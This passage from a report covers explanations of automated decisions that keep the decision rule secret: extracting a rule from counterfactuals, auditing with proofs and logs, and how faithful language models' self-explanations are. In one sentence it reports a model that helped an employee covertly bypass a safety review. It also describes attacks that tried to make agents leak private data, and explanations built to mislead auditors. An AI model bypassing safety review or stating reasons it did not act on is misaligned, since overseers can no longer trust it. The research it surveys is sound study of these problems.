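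Adding noise to the model as well gave more protection. With a setting of 0.1 in the model, the copy agreed with the model at most 76% of the time when the explainer had no noise and 70% when it did. But the counterfactuals became even less realistic, and noise in the model also makes its decisions worse. On the brain-activity data, the strongest setting reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 85%.

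Ezzeddine and colleagues did not report how well the attack would have worked with outcomes alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 72% agreement came from the noisy counterfactuals. If outcomes alone would have given the attacker nearly as much, the owner could have sent accurate explanations at little extra risk.

### Hiding the applicant's data instead

Some work on private explanations protects the person asking for the explanation instead of the decision maker. A loan applicant might want to find out, without showing the lender their finances, what it would take to be accepted, perhaps because they can apply only a few times. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an applicant can find the most similar person whom the lender has accepted.

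Two servers each hold a copy of the accepted cases. The applicant disguises their features *x* by adding multiples of a random list of numbers *Z*, and sends *x* + *α*₁*Z* to one server and *x* + *α*₂*Z* to the other. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so each message on its own looks completely random. For every accepted case, each server calculates the squared distance from the disguised features. To mask the result, both servers add the same secret random number, each multiplying it by its own *α* first. The applicant removes a term they already know and is left with two equations for each case:

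answer 1 = *d* + *α*₁*r*
answer 2 = *d* + *α*₂*r*

The distance *d* and the leftover randomness *r* are the same in both, so the applicant can solve for *d*. They then compare the distances to find the nearest accepted case, and use a related method to download it without revealing which case they chose.

Suppose the applicant is at (5, 6) and the accepted cases are (9, 6), (8, 5) and (10, 9). The squared distances are 16, 10 and 34, so the applicant downloads (8, 5). In the basic version, they learn all three distances, which reveal something about the other two people. Another version gives them only the differences between consecutive distances, here 6 and −24, which are enough to find the nearest case. Meel and colleagues show that this reduces what the applicant learns about the database, but the applicant still learns something.

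The applicant's privacy depends on the servers never comparing messages. Anyone who had both messages, including a lender that controlled both servers, could subtract one from the other, work out *Z* and recover the applicant's features.

The method does not protect the decision rule, because the applicant still receives an exact accepted case, which is another customer's record. The method could even make the rule harder to protect, because a lender that can't see applicants' queries can't tell an ordinary applicant from someone systematically mapping the decision boundary.

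## Checking explanations while the rule stays secret

The more an owner hides, the harder it is for others to check whether its explanations are true. One applicant can check very little, a group who compare answers can check more, and an official auditor who can inspect the system can check more still.

### What one person can test

The system told the rejected requester at (5, 6) that *a* = 8 would have been enough. They can test this only by raising *a* to 8 and applying again, which could take years if *a* stands for income. If the system then accepts them, the statement was probably true. But they still won't know whether a smaller change would have worked, or whether someone from another group would have needed less.

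If the system refuses the requester again, the explanation may have been false. But the owner may also have raised the threshold since then, the new safeguards may have made the data more sensitive, or someone may have entered the wrong score. To tell these apart, the requester would need to know which rule the owner used on each date, and the owner is keeping that secret.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a remote user can't detect a false explanation from a single answer. They compare the owner to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames something else. In their model, the owner may use some features and not others, and a rule is legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes the outcome. A dishonest owner can answer each request as follows:

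1. Decide with the real rule, which uses forbidden features.
2. Invent a legitimate rule that gives the same outcome for this one request.
3. Explain the invented rule.

A suitable rule always exists. The crudest one refuses anyone with exactly this person's permitted features and accepts everyone else, but there are many better ones. Every legitimate accept-or-refuse rule can be paired with the rule that reverses all its outcomes, and exactly one of the two agrees with the real decision about this person, so half of all legitimate rules are suitable. If the real rule is a decision tree, the owner can delete the questions about forbidden features and keep the branches that this person followed.

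The resulting explanation is accurate for the invented rule and consistent with everything the person can see, so they could not detect the lie however carefully they read it.

### What several answers add

People can detect the lie by comparing answers, because the owner invents a new rule each time and the rules can contradict one another. In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, a club turns away a 62-year-old in disguise and blames the disguise, but lets in a 49-year-old dressed the same way.

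They call two inputs an incoherent pair if the permitted features are identical but the outcomes differ. They prove that a rule is legitimate if and only if it has no such pair. Testing every possible input would therefore show whether a rule is legitimate, but even a modest number of features makes that impossible.

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard the pairs are to find by chance, using 30 small neural networks trained on German credit data. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features, and replaced each test applicant's values for them with another applicant's. Replacing all four changed the outcome in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. At those rates, an observer would need about 106 pairs and 1,700 pairs, respectively, for a 99% chance of finding one with different outcomes. The paper's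 figures are 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance. Nobody had designed these networks to discriminate, and a rule that relied heavily on sex would be easier to detect.

A program can easily generate pairs of applicants that match on every permitted feature, unless the owner limits queries. Real applicants rarely match that closely, and they may not know all the permitted features. If a lender refuses one of two apparently identical applicants, the cause could be an entry in a credit file that neither has seen.

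A bare counterfactual is also hard to contradict. The statement that *a* = 8 would have been enough for the request at (5, 6) is false only if the system would refuse the same person at (8, 6). It remains true even if the owner secretly applies a lower threshold to another group, as in the earlier example, and accepts one of its members at (7, 6). A stronger claim would give other people more ways to disprove it. If the owner had added that no smaller increase in *a* would have been enough for anyone, the acceptance at (7, 6) would have disproved that claim.

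### Counterfactuals that hide a difference between groups

An auditor might compare groups by measuring how much their members would have to change to get a better outcome. If women's counterfactuals are on average much farther than men's, the model is probably treating women worse. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built models that pass this test while favouring one group.

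Many methods search for a counterfactual by adjusting the person's own data step by step. They stop when no small adjustment helps, even if there is a much closer counterfactual in another direction. Slack and colleagues exploited this by training neural networks so that the search ends far away for both groups when it starts from the real data, but close by for the favoured group when it starts from slightly altered data. In one loan example, the alteration changed a man's age by half a year. The model's owner can then run the ordinary search for the auditor and the altered one for favoured customers.

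These results are for the search method that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The crime data describe communities rather than people, and the protected group is mainly Black communities. In the credit data, the protected group is women. The cost is the average distance to the counterfactual.

| | Crime data | German credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 35.68 | 5.65 |
| Other group | 35.31 | 5.08 |
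| Other group, altered start | 1.76 | 3.16 |

On the crime data, the change the favoured group needed for a better outcome shrank by a factor of 20, while the auditor would have seen almost no difference between the groups. On the credit data, which had only 7 usable features instead of 99, it shrank by a factor of about 1.6. Accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. These counterfactuals can all be true, since the changed case does get the better outcome, but they give the misleading impression that nothing closer was available.

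Auditors can defend themselves by adding random noise to the starting point. On the crime data, this reduced the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to about 75%. Using fewer features or a smaller model also helped. The attack assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will run. An auditor could therefore keep the choice of search private, though Slack and colleagues point out that regulators often publish their tests.

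*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which the developer builds the model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. Instead of inspecting such explanations, an auditor who can query the model would do better to run a search that is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual.

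### Comparing how a model treats matched applicants

Two groups can also get the same outcomes for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give the example of two financially similar applicants who both get a loan, one because of credit score and income, and the other because of employment history and collateral. They argue that this is unequal treatment under US credit law.

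Despite its name, the Counterfactual Explanation Consistency test compares feature attributions rather than counterfactual explanations in the sense used here. It pairs each applicant with the most financially similar person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome, such as having repaid a loan. It then calculates how much each feature moved each person's score away from a baseline, and measures how much the two sets of attributions differ in direction. The result runs from 0 for identical directions to 1 for opposite ones.

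Both people need to be measured against the same baseline. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the match earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. They are $10,000 and $7,000 above their own groups' averages, so income appears to matter less for the match even if the model treats it identically. If both are compared with the first group's average, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above it, which reflects the $2,000 difference in their incomes.

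On German credit data, an ordinary neural network gave 68% of test applicants the same outcome as their match but for different reasons, by this measure. Three of the five methods for making outcomes fairer raised the figure to about 90%, because they forced outcomes to agree without changing how the model reached them. Training the network to do well on the new measure reduced the figure to 17%. On US mortgage data from 2024, it fell from 51% to 1%.

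The measure can mislead, however, because matched applicants are rarely identical. In the credit version of the toy rule with a baseline of (6, 4), an applicant at (5, 6) and a match with the same finances score 0.30 if members of the other group get 2 extra points. If the rule is the same for both groups but the match is at (6, 6), the pair scores 0.38. The fair rule looks worse because the match earns one point more. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people leave a residue, which shrinks as the matches get closer. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. The test also requires access to the model's internals, so an auditor could run it but a group of applicants could not.

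### What an explanation rules out

To audit a hidden rule from its explanations, someone has to use them to eliminate possibilities. Günther and colleagues define this precisely. Let *F* be the set of rules that the recipient considers possible, *f* the actual rule and *x*₀ the request. The outcome and the explanation narrow the set in two steps:

*F*(outcome) = all rules *g* in *F* with *g*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀)

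*F*(explanation) = all rules in *F*(outcome) for which the explanation is also valid

An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outcomes on other cases. More exactly, for a random sample of other requests, there must be some chance that a rule in *F*(outcome) can produce a combination of outcomes that no rule in *F*(explanation) can. An explanation that rules out only a few odd rules is not informative if the remaining rules can still produce any combination of outcomes.

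By this definition, a counterfactual that names an arbitrary accepted request is uninformative if the rule could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth. A recipient who learns that (8, 6) passes still can't be certain about (8.1, 6) or (8, 5.9), because a jagged enough rule could accept the first point and refuse both neighbours. Any finite number of such counterfactuals is also uninformative, because a jagged rule can fit them all and still give any decision on other requests.

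A counterfactual is informative if the recipient knows that the rule is simple, for example a tree with a limited number of levels, or if the owner guarantees that the counterfactual is the nearest one. In the toy example, the nearest accepted request to (5, 6) is (7.4, 4.8), at a distance of about 2.7. With the guarantee, the recipient knows that the system accepts no request inside the disc of that radius around (5, 6). But most methods in use search approximately, so they can't give this guarantee.

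The explanation cards described earlier also add a guarantee. In that work, Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if it lies in a box of feature values where every case gets the better outcome. They also define stability around the original case, meaning the same change would work for everyone in a box around that person. They prove that either kind of stability makes the counterfactual informative, and that a counterfactual with neither is uninformative when the rule could be any continuous function.

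Knowing only that going further in one direction is safe doesn't help, because that covers a single line through the space of possible applicants, and a random applicant has zero chance of falling exactly on it.

One of their cards explains why a model predicted a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The counterfactual is a master's degree and 32 hours a week. According to the card, this remains valid for longer hours, but only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's. Without the card, few people would suspect that a doctorate might invalidate the counterfactual.

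A card is also easier to check than a bare counterfactual because nobody has to match a single point exactly. Anyone who falls inside the box and is refused has shown that the card is false or out of date. But the box is part of the decision rule. In this example, the researchers read it directly from one branch of a decision tree, and someone who collected a card for every branch that leads to acceptance would have the whole tree.

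The central difficulty in auditing a secret rule through its explanations is that the auditor needs explanations that rule out unlawful possibilities, and any such explanation also brings a copier closer to the actual rule. An owner can't rely on uninformative explanations to protect the secret either. The definition of "uninformative" concerns what someone can conclude with certainty, but a copier only needs to be right most of the time. The extraction attacks described earlier succeed because real models are seldom as irregular as the theory allows.

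### Checking one property without copying the rule

An auditor who has only outcomes and explanations, and assumes nothing about the rule, cannot establish that it *never* uses a forbidden feature without learning the whole rule. The rule could discriminate in a single case out of millions, so the auditor would have to test every case, and the results would amount to a complete copy of the rule.

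Most audits need less than that. One well-chosen pair of cases may be enough to prove that a rule is unlawful. Under the two secret thresholds, a request at (7, 6) leads to an offer of 4 for a member of one group and is accepted for a member of the other. This pair shows the unequal treatment but reveals little about how the system weighs safeguards against sensitivity.

An auditor can also accept a small margin of error. If they submit 300 random pairs that differ only in the forbidden feature and find no difference in outcome, they can be 95% confident that the feature matters in fewer than 1% of cases, no matter how many features the rule has. They would have to draw the pairs from the people the rule affects, and they could still miss discrimination against a very small group.

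Knowing the form of the rule helps further. Suppose a linear rule has 20 features and we only want to know whether one group faces a higher threshold. Copying the rule takes 20 suitable points on the decision boundary, but comparing the thresholds takes only two, one for each group, with everything else held equal. In the toy example, these could be (8, 6) and (7, 6). Many different pairs of parallel lines pass through those two points, so the points don't determine the rule.

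How much of the rule stays secret depends on the type of explanation. If the rule is linear and the owner gives the nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance, a single explanation reveals the whole rule. An owner who wants to allow tests while keeping the rule secret should give counterfactuals that change one named feature, or let the auditor see only outcomes.

### Giving an auditor more access than the public

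The 300 pairs produce 600 outcomes, which someone could also use to train a copy of the rule. If a regulator keeps the outcomes confidential and publishes only its finding, the public learns one fact about the rule and competitors get no training data. Checking the rule conflicts much less with keeping it secret when the checkers are not the people the owner wants to hide it from. EU law already works this way when a controller claims a trade secret.

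In a confidential inspection, the auditor examines the rule itself under a duty of secrecy, perhaps on the owner's premises or on a machine from which nobody can copy files. If the rule is a written policy, the auditor can read it. If it is a trained model, they can submit any case, search for the nearest counterfactuals with their own method, and check whether any are closer than those in the owner's explanations. They can also review all the explanations the owner sent in a year to see whether the owner consistently steered one group towards harder changes.

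The auditor still has to establish that the rule on the machine is the one that made the decisions. Rerunning past decisions helps. If 300 chosen at random all come out the same, the two rules probably disagree on fewer than 1% of similar cases. But this works only if the owner's records are complete and unaltered. The public also has to trust the auditor, since nobody outside can repeat the inspection. Cryptography can reduce the need to trust both the records and the auditor.

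### Committing to one rule

A cryptographic commitment lets an owner fix a rule publicly without revealing it. In a simple version, the owner joins the rule to a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. The owner then publishes the string. Nobody can work backwards from it to the rule, and the owner can't later pass off a different rule as the original, because finding one that produces the same string is practically impossible.

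The random number matters for simple rules. Without it, someone who suspected that the toy rule was 2*a* − *b* ≥ 10 could hash that formula and compare the result with the published string.

If an auditor later inspects the rule, the owner gives the auditor the random number. The auditor can then recalculate the string and confirm that this is the rule the owner committed to. An owner that changes its rule has to publish a new commitment, so the applicant who returns with *a* = 8 and is refused would at least know whether the rule had changed since the first decision.

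A commitment alone does not show that the owner used the committed rule, because the owner could publish the commitment and then decide some other way. The owner therefore has to link each decision and explanation to the commitment, ideally in a way that the applicant can check without seeing the rule.

### Proving that an explanation came from the committed rule

A zero-knowledge proof makes this link by letting one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

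Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) applied this to explanations in *ExpProof*, and know of no earlier work that did. They were concerned about owners who use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or who tune the explanation method until the result looks innocent. They rejected the alternative of having customers compare answers because it puts the whole burden on customers, who can't collect enough answers.

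In their system, the general design of a bank's model is public, and the bank first commits to the model's weights. When a customer submits their data, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The explanations use LIME, which here fits a linear formula to the model's results for sampled cases close to the customer's. The explanation consists of the largest weights in that formula.

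The proof has to cover each step:

1. **Sampling.** The bank commits to a random number in advance and the customer sends another. The two together determine the sampled cases, so the bank can't pick cases that make the explanation look better.
2. **Running the model.** The bank proves that the committed weights give the stated result for every sampled case.
3. **Weighting.** LIME can give closer cases more weight, using an exponential function that is awkward to prove. The bank proves that it took each value from a fixed table.
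4. **Fitting the formula.** The bank doesn't have to prove every step of the fitting. It supplies the answer along with a second calculation that limits how far the answer can be from the best possible one.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets with 14 to 23 features. The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units, which have only a few hundred weights, and random forests of five or six trees. With 300 sampled cases per explanation, these were the costs for neural networks on a server with 64 processors:

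| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

An applicant could check such a proof on an ordinary computer, and a lender with days to reply could easily spend five minutes producing one for each refusal. An access system that has to answer in milliseconds could send the proof later. It is less clear how much more computation the proofs would take for the much larger models that some lenders use. The proof software also required rounded weights, which reduced the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point. A lender would have to use the rounded model to make its decisions, or the proof would apply to a slightly different rule.

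Yadav and colleagues did not produce proofs for counterfactual explanations, but BorderLIME does something similar. It starts from the customer's data and moves outwards in several random directions until the outcome changes. It then explains the model at the closest such point it finds, which is itself a counterfactual.

A bare counterfactual should take less computation to prove than a LIME explanation, because the bank would have to run the model on only two cases, the original and the changed one. The proof would show that the counterfactual is true but not that it is the nearest one, so an owner could still steer the applicant as Slack and colleagues described. Ruling that out would take a further proof that the outcome stays the same for every case within a certain distance of the original. Yadav and colleagues mention earlier work that proves such a distance for neural networks, which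 they describe as a calculation an owner could do once in advance.

The proof reveals nothing about the model beyond what the decision and explanation already reveal, but it doesn't reduce what they reveal either. Someone who collects enough verified counterfactuals can still copy the rule, and can now be sure that each counterfactual is accurate.

### Proving other things about a rule

A bank can also train a model so that its true explanations look harmless while its decisions are biased, and every proof in ExpProof would still succeed. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. It proves that the committed model came from running the stated training procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing either the model or the data. A bank that had secretly added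 a term to the training procedure to produce harmless explanations could not create a valid proof. However, the proof does not rule out bias that the model learned from biased lending records through standard training.

Other proofs certify the property an auditor cares about, without using explanations. In the general form, described in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the owner proves that a secret model has a stated property, such as accuracy or fairness, on a given test dataset. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) does this for calibration, which means that a model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. It is meant to catch providers who make a model artificially uncertain as a cover for turning some people away. The proof sorts test cases by the model's confidence, compares confidence with accuracy in each group, and alerts the auditor if the gap exceeds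 a public limit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for language models, where the auditor learns nothing about the committed weights except that they reach a stated result on public text.

These proofs largely remove the conflict between auditing and secrecy for the property being proved. The owner of the toy rule could prove that its committed formula gives group membership a weight of zero, without revealing the other weights or the threshold. The proof would cover every possible request, which no feasible number of test cases could do.

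Someone still has to choose the right property to prove. A rule that ignores nationality can use postcode to much the same effect, and a proof that it ignores nationality would still be valid. When a property is measured on test data, the choice of data matters just as much. If the owner picks the test cases or knows them in advance, it can train the model to do well on those and badly on others, so an auditor should choose the cases after the owner has committed to the model.

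### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Proofs cover individual decisions, but an auditor also needs to know that the owner has kept a record of all of them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If the owner later changes or deletes an entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. Correcting that stored hash changes the next entry's own hash, which creates a mismatch in the entry after it. The owner regularly publishes the latest hash or sends it to the regulator, so the owner can't rebuild the chain unnoticed.

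Each entry would need to record the input, the outcome, any modified offer, the explanation and the commitment to the rule in force. The person concerned could get a receipt with the hash of their entry and use it to check later that the entry is still there. Personal data would stay in a separate protected file, and the log would contain only a commitment to that data.

Such a log reveals later changes to an entry, but it does not stop the owner from writing a false one. The owner could still cite the paper rule for every decision, as described earlier. If each entry also contains a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can't attribute an outcome to a rule that would not have produced it. The owner could still leave out a decision, and receipts help expose that only if the people affected get them and compare them with the log.

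### Correct calculations with wrong inputs

None of these methods checks whether the input is correct. In the earlier example, Aisha's bank refused her a mortgage because its records overstated her debt. The bank could commit to its rule, log the decision and prove that the rule refuses anyone with that much debt and her income. Every check would succeed, even though she should have got the mortgage. A credit agency could sign the data it supplies, but the signature would prove only where the debt figure came from. Aisha can't know that the figure is wrong unless she sees it.

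The rule can be wrong in the same way. A cryptographic proof can establish that the owner of the toy system applied 2*a* − *b* ≥ 10 to every request all year, for members of both groups. But whether a point of safeguards makes up for two points of sensitivity depends on what happened to the data after release, which the proof does not cover.

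## Decisions made by language models

A lender's scoring formula uses the same inputs for every applicant and gives the same outcome whenever their values are the same. A language model's decision rule is harder to define because it is partly written and partly learned. If a hospital instructs a model to release records only for treatment or approved research, the model's training determines what it counts as treatment and what it does in cases the instruction doesn't cover.

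Written instructions can also have effects that are hard to predict from reading them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why one model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and traced the behaviour to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

### What counts as a changed request

Free text has no fixed list of features, so "nearest" has to be defined differently. Two options are to count the edits needed to turn one text into another and to compare the texts' meanings numerically. Neither measure closely tracks what matters to a decision. For example, adding the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse a request, and rewriting the whole text may leave the facts unchanged.

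The same text can also get different answers, because models usually pick their words partly at random. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that whether they refused a prompt depended partly on the reasoning they happened to produce. If a model refuses a request three times in ten, someone it has refused could send the same request again.

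A counterfactual therefore has to describe a change in how often the model refuses. Let *r*(*x*) be the share of runs in which it refuses request *x*. A changed request *x*′ is a counterfactual if

*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x*′) ≥ *δ*

where *δ* is a margin fixed in advance. Karvonen and colleagues used this approach for many kinds of behaviour, with 30 runs for each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

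In 26 of 30 runs, a model misstated which numbers a short piece of code could produce. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 of 30 without changing what the code did. An access system could similarly approve a request because of an irrelevant word. A counterfactual based on that word would be true, but it would teach the requester to get approval through wording alone. An owner can avoid this by measuring the distance between requests by their facts, such as purpose and safeguards, and checking that changing those facts changes the outcome under several wordings.

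The owner can also remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used this setting to repeat 1,264 questions unchanged and got the same choice every time. Some commercial models don't offer this setting, so an owner using one would need to run each request several times and use the majority decision.

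### Whether models know what would change their decisions

The easiest way to get a counterfactual from a language model is to ask for one. Researchers test the answer by submitting the changed input in a new conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier decision.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three simple tasks: predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's decision on every possible input and find the true nearest counterfactual, which is impossible with ordinary text. They asked the models for counterfactuals both with and without an instruction to make the smallest change that would alter the decision.

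| Average over the seven models | No instruction on size | Smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome really changed (income task) | 97% | 36% |
| Counterfactual was the nearest possible (all tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

Without the instruction, the models favored large changes that were likely to alter the outcome. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to describe a house it would price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This is a true counterfactual, but the owner of an ordinary house learns almost nothing from it. With the instruction, o3's changes were tiny, and about 60% of them did not alter the outcome.

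The failures may have occurred because the models did not consider what they themselves would decide. One model's written reasoning described the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system and never mentioned the model's own decisions. Bad arithmetic does not explain the failures, at least in the stronger models, because o3 always identified which of four candidates was closest to the original. Unstable decisions do not explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for a third model, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

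Results on ordinary text depend heavily on model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on two tasks. In the first, each model had to edit a film review so that its own judgment of the review would switch between positive and negative. In the second, it had to edit a passage so that it would give a different answer about whether a statement followed from the passage. The share of edits that changed the model's own answer ranged from 3% for the smallest model to 96.5%, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. The largest models, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, still failed about one time in ten. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) also found many failures among seven models on six datasets.

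Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but they tested no very small models and their task required much more precision. It is harder to find the exact income or blood pressure at which a decision changes than to reverse a film review, where swapping "dull" for "engaging" is usually enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text each edit preserved, but could not tell whether a smaller edit would have worked.

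When the model first listed the words behind its decision and then edited them, its edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as relevant, but they did not change the model's answer more reliably. An explanation can thus look better to a human reader without being more accurate.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Training may also help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of real prompt edits, and the models became much better at predicting whether other edits would change their own behaviour, even on kinds of prompt not used in training.

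For a single decision, an owner doesn't need to rely on the model's self-knowledge, because it can run the changed request. It could ask the model for a large change that alters the decision, then test smaller changes between that one and the original request. This takes a few dozen runs and produces a counterfactual that the owner has checked.

### Whether the stated reason caused the refusal

Language models usually give a reason when they refuse potentially harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models gave an ethical reason in 70% of such refusals, cited a policy in 6%, cited a lack of ability in 1% and gave no reason in 23%. The reasons they gave may differ from what caused the refusals.

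Rastogi tested this link in a different kind of rejection. Models chose between candidate answers to a factual question, where each candidate had a short profile, and then identified which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In one case, a model rejected a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect.

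The overall results were much less consistent. When three models chose between four candidates, supplying the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. The effect was not significant with three other models, or when the original three chose between six candidates. The strongest result in the six-candidate version was that adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected profile changed the choice more often than adding it to a profile the model hadn't mentioned. Some of the switches may therefore have had little to do with the content of the stated reason. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile.

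Self-explanations contain some information about a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation helps others predict its behaviour on related inputs more than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer, even a stronger one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations helped both people and other models make predictions, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers had changed the inputs.

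An explanation that is useful on average can still be wrong about a particular refusal. A US lender that copied a model's stated reason into an adverse action notice would risk breaking the rule that the notice must give the actual reasons. The lender would need to test the reason first, for example by changing the named factor and running the application again.

### Letting an explicit rule decide

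In the data access controller described earlier, a language model reads the policies, makes the decision and cites the policies it relied on. Freiberger proposes something similar for consent requests, where the model quotes the website's privacy policy as evidence and gives reasoning that the user can review. An auditor can check that a quotation is genuine, but not that it led to the decision.

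In the alternative design, an explicit rule outside the model determines the decision, and the model at most puts the result into words. Merhout and Inclezan's nurse-scheduling program is close to this design, but it uses fixed sentence templates instead of a language model. It explains an assignment by forcing the alternative and reporting the policies that the alternative breaks. These are the same policies that produced the assignment, so the program can't substitute a more flattering reason.

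The program's explanations can still overstate what its search found. When a user asked why a nurse was not on a particular day shift, the search for an alternative schedule would not finish, so the program stopped it and used the best schedule found so far. The explanation still stated that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, which an unfinished search can't establish. In a survey of 12 people, nine said this explanation made sense on first reading, but five wanted more information.

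#### Decisions that follow from earlier ones

Many privacy decisions aren't covered by a written policy. ARIEL, described by Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, uses the person's own past decisions. A user who let a bank have their full social security number to open an account would presumably let the same bank have part of it for the same purpose, and a user who refused to share part of it would presumably refuse to share all of it.

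A language model first arranges each kind of information in a request on a ladder from least to most risky, for example by how sensitive the data are or how little the user trusts the recipient. A new request then goes through these steps:

1. Find earlier requests that differ from it in at most one respect.
2. Place the two differing values on the relevant ladder.
3. Count a vote for approval if the user approved something at least as risky, and a vote for refusal if the user refused something no riskier.
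4. Follow the majority, or ask the user if there is none.

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on survey answers about smart-home and student data. They scored approvals with F1, which combines the share of the system's approvals that were right with the share of the user's approvals that it found. On the student data, ARIEL scored 84.8%, while GPT-5 scored 74.4% when it judged requests directly from the user's past answers and could decline to judge.

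Most of that gain came from choosing which requests to answer. ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and would have passed the rest to the user. GPT-5 alone scored 82.0% on those same 1,603 requests, so the explicit rule improved accuracy only slightly. However, the rule also identified the cases that past decisions could settle, and it left a traceable reason.

The ladders are the weak point because a language model still builds them. In a sample of 20 errors, ten came from a badly ordered ladder, five from putting a value on the wrong rung and five from users contradicting their own earlier answers. If a user had mentioned housemates only once, for example, the model had little basis for judging how much the user trusted them. The record is meant only for the user, because telling a refused requester which earlier decision led to the refusal would reveal the user's dealings with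 somebody else.

#### Checking what leaves the system

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system in which the language model plans a task but does not decide who receives private data. GAAP keeps a table of permissions, each of which allows or forbids sharing one item with one recipient. The model writes its plan as a simple program. GAAP runs the program, tracks where each private item goes and checks the table before sending anything out. If the table has no matching entry, GAAP asks the user and can save the answer.

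In tests with 20 tasks and seven kinds of attack, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data, while a version that relied on a second language model to judge each action let some through. But GAAP completed up to 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, took 188 seconds per task instead of 28, and interrupted the user 1.5 times per task on average.

GAAP also hides refusals from outsiders, because an attacker could learn something from seeing which actions failed. When it blocks a message, it treats the refusal itself as private data. It can explain the refusal fully to the user but gives the intended recipient no explanation.

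The four systems would leave an auditor with quite different records:

| System | What decides | What an auditor could read | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data access controller described earlier | A language model | The request, policies cited, outcome, conditions and model settings | Whether the cited policies led to the outcome |
| Nurse scheduling (Merhout and Inclezan) | Written policies with penalties | The policies, the schedule, and the policies that the alternative breaks | Whether a better alternative exists, if the search stopped early |
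| ARIEL (Flemings and colleagues) | Rules applied to past decisions | The earlier requests, the ladders and the rule applied | Why the model ordered the ladders as it did |
| GAAP (Stanley and colleagues) | The user's permissions | The permissions, and a log of each item shared, with the recipient, time and content | Whether the descriptions of outside services are accurate, and what the user shared by other means |

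The explicit rules give better records partly because they leave the hard judgements to people, who have to write the policies or answer the questions. If a user approves everything to stop the interruptions, the log will accurately record poor decisions. A log that contains the shared data needs as much protection as the data themselves.

If a language model writes the message that gives the result, the owner has to check the wording too. A program can compare the policy, item and recipient named in the message with those in the record, and use a template instead if they differ.

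### Agents that bargain

An agent that negotiates for someone usually has a private limit, such as the lowest refund its client would accept. Counterfactual explanations are particularly risky for such an agent. If it rejects $140 and truthfully names the smallest offer it would have accepted, it discloses the limit.

Its offers can disclose the limit even if its messages don't. Suppose an agent selling a bicycle asks for $600, then $540, then $504. Each time, it closes the same fraction *k* of the gap between its current price and its limit *L*:

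next price = current price − *k* × (current price − *L*)

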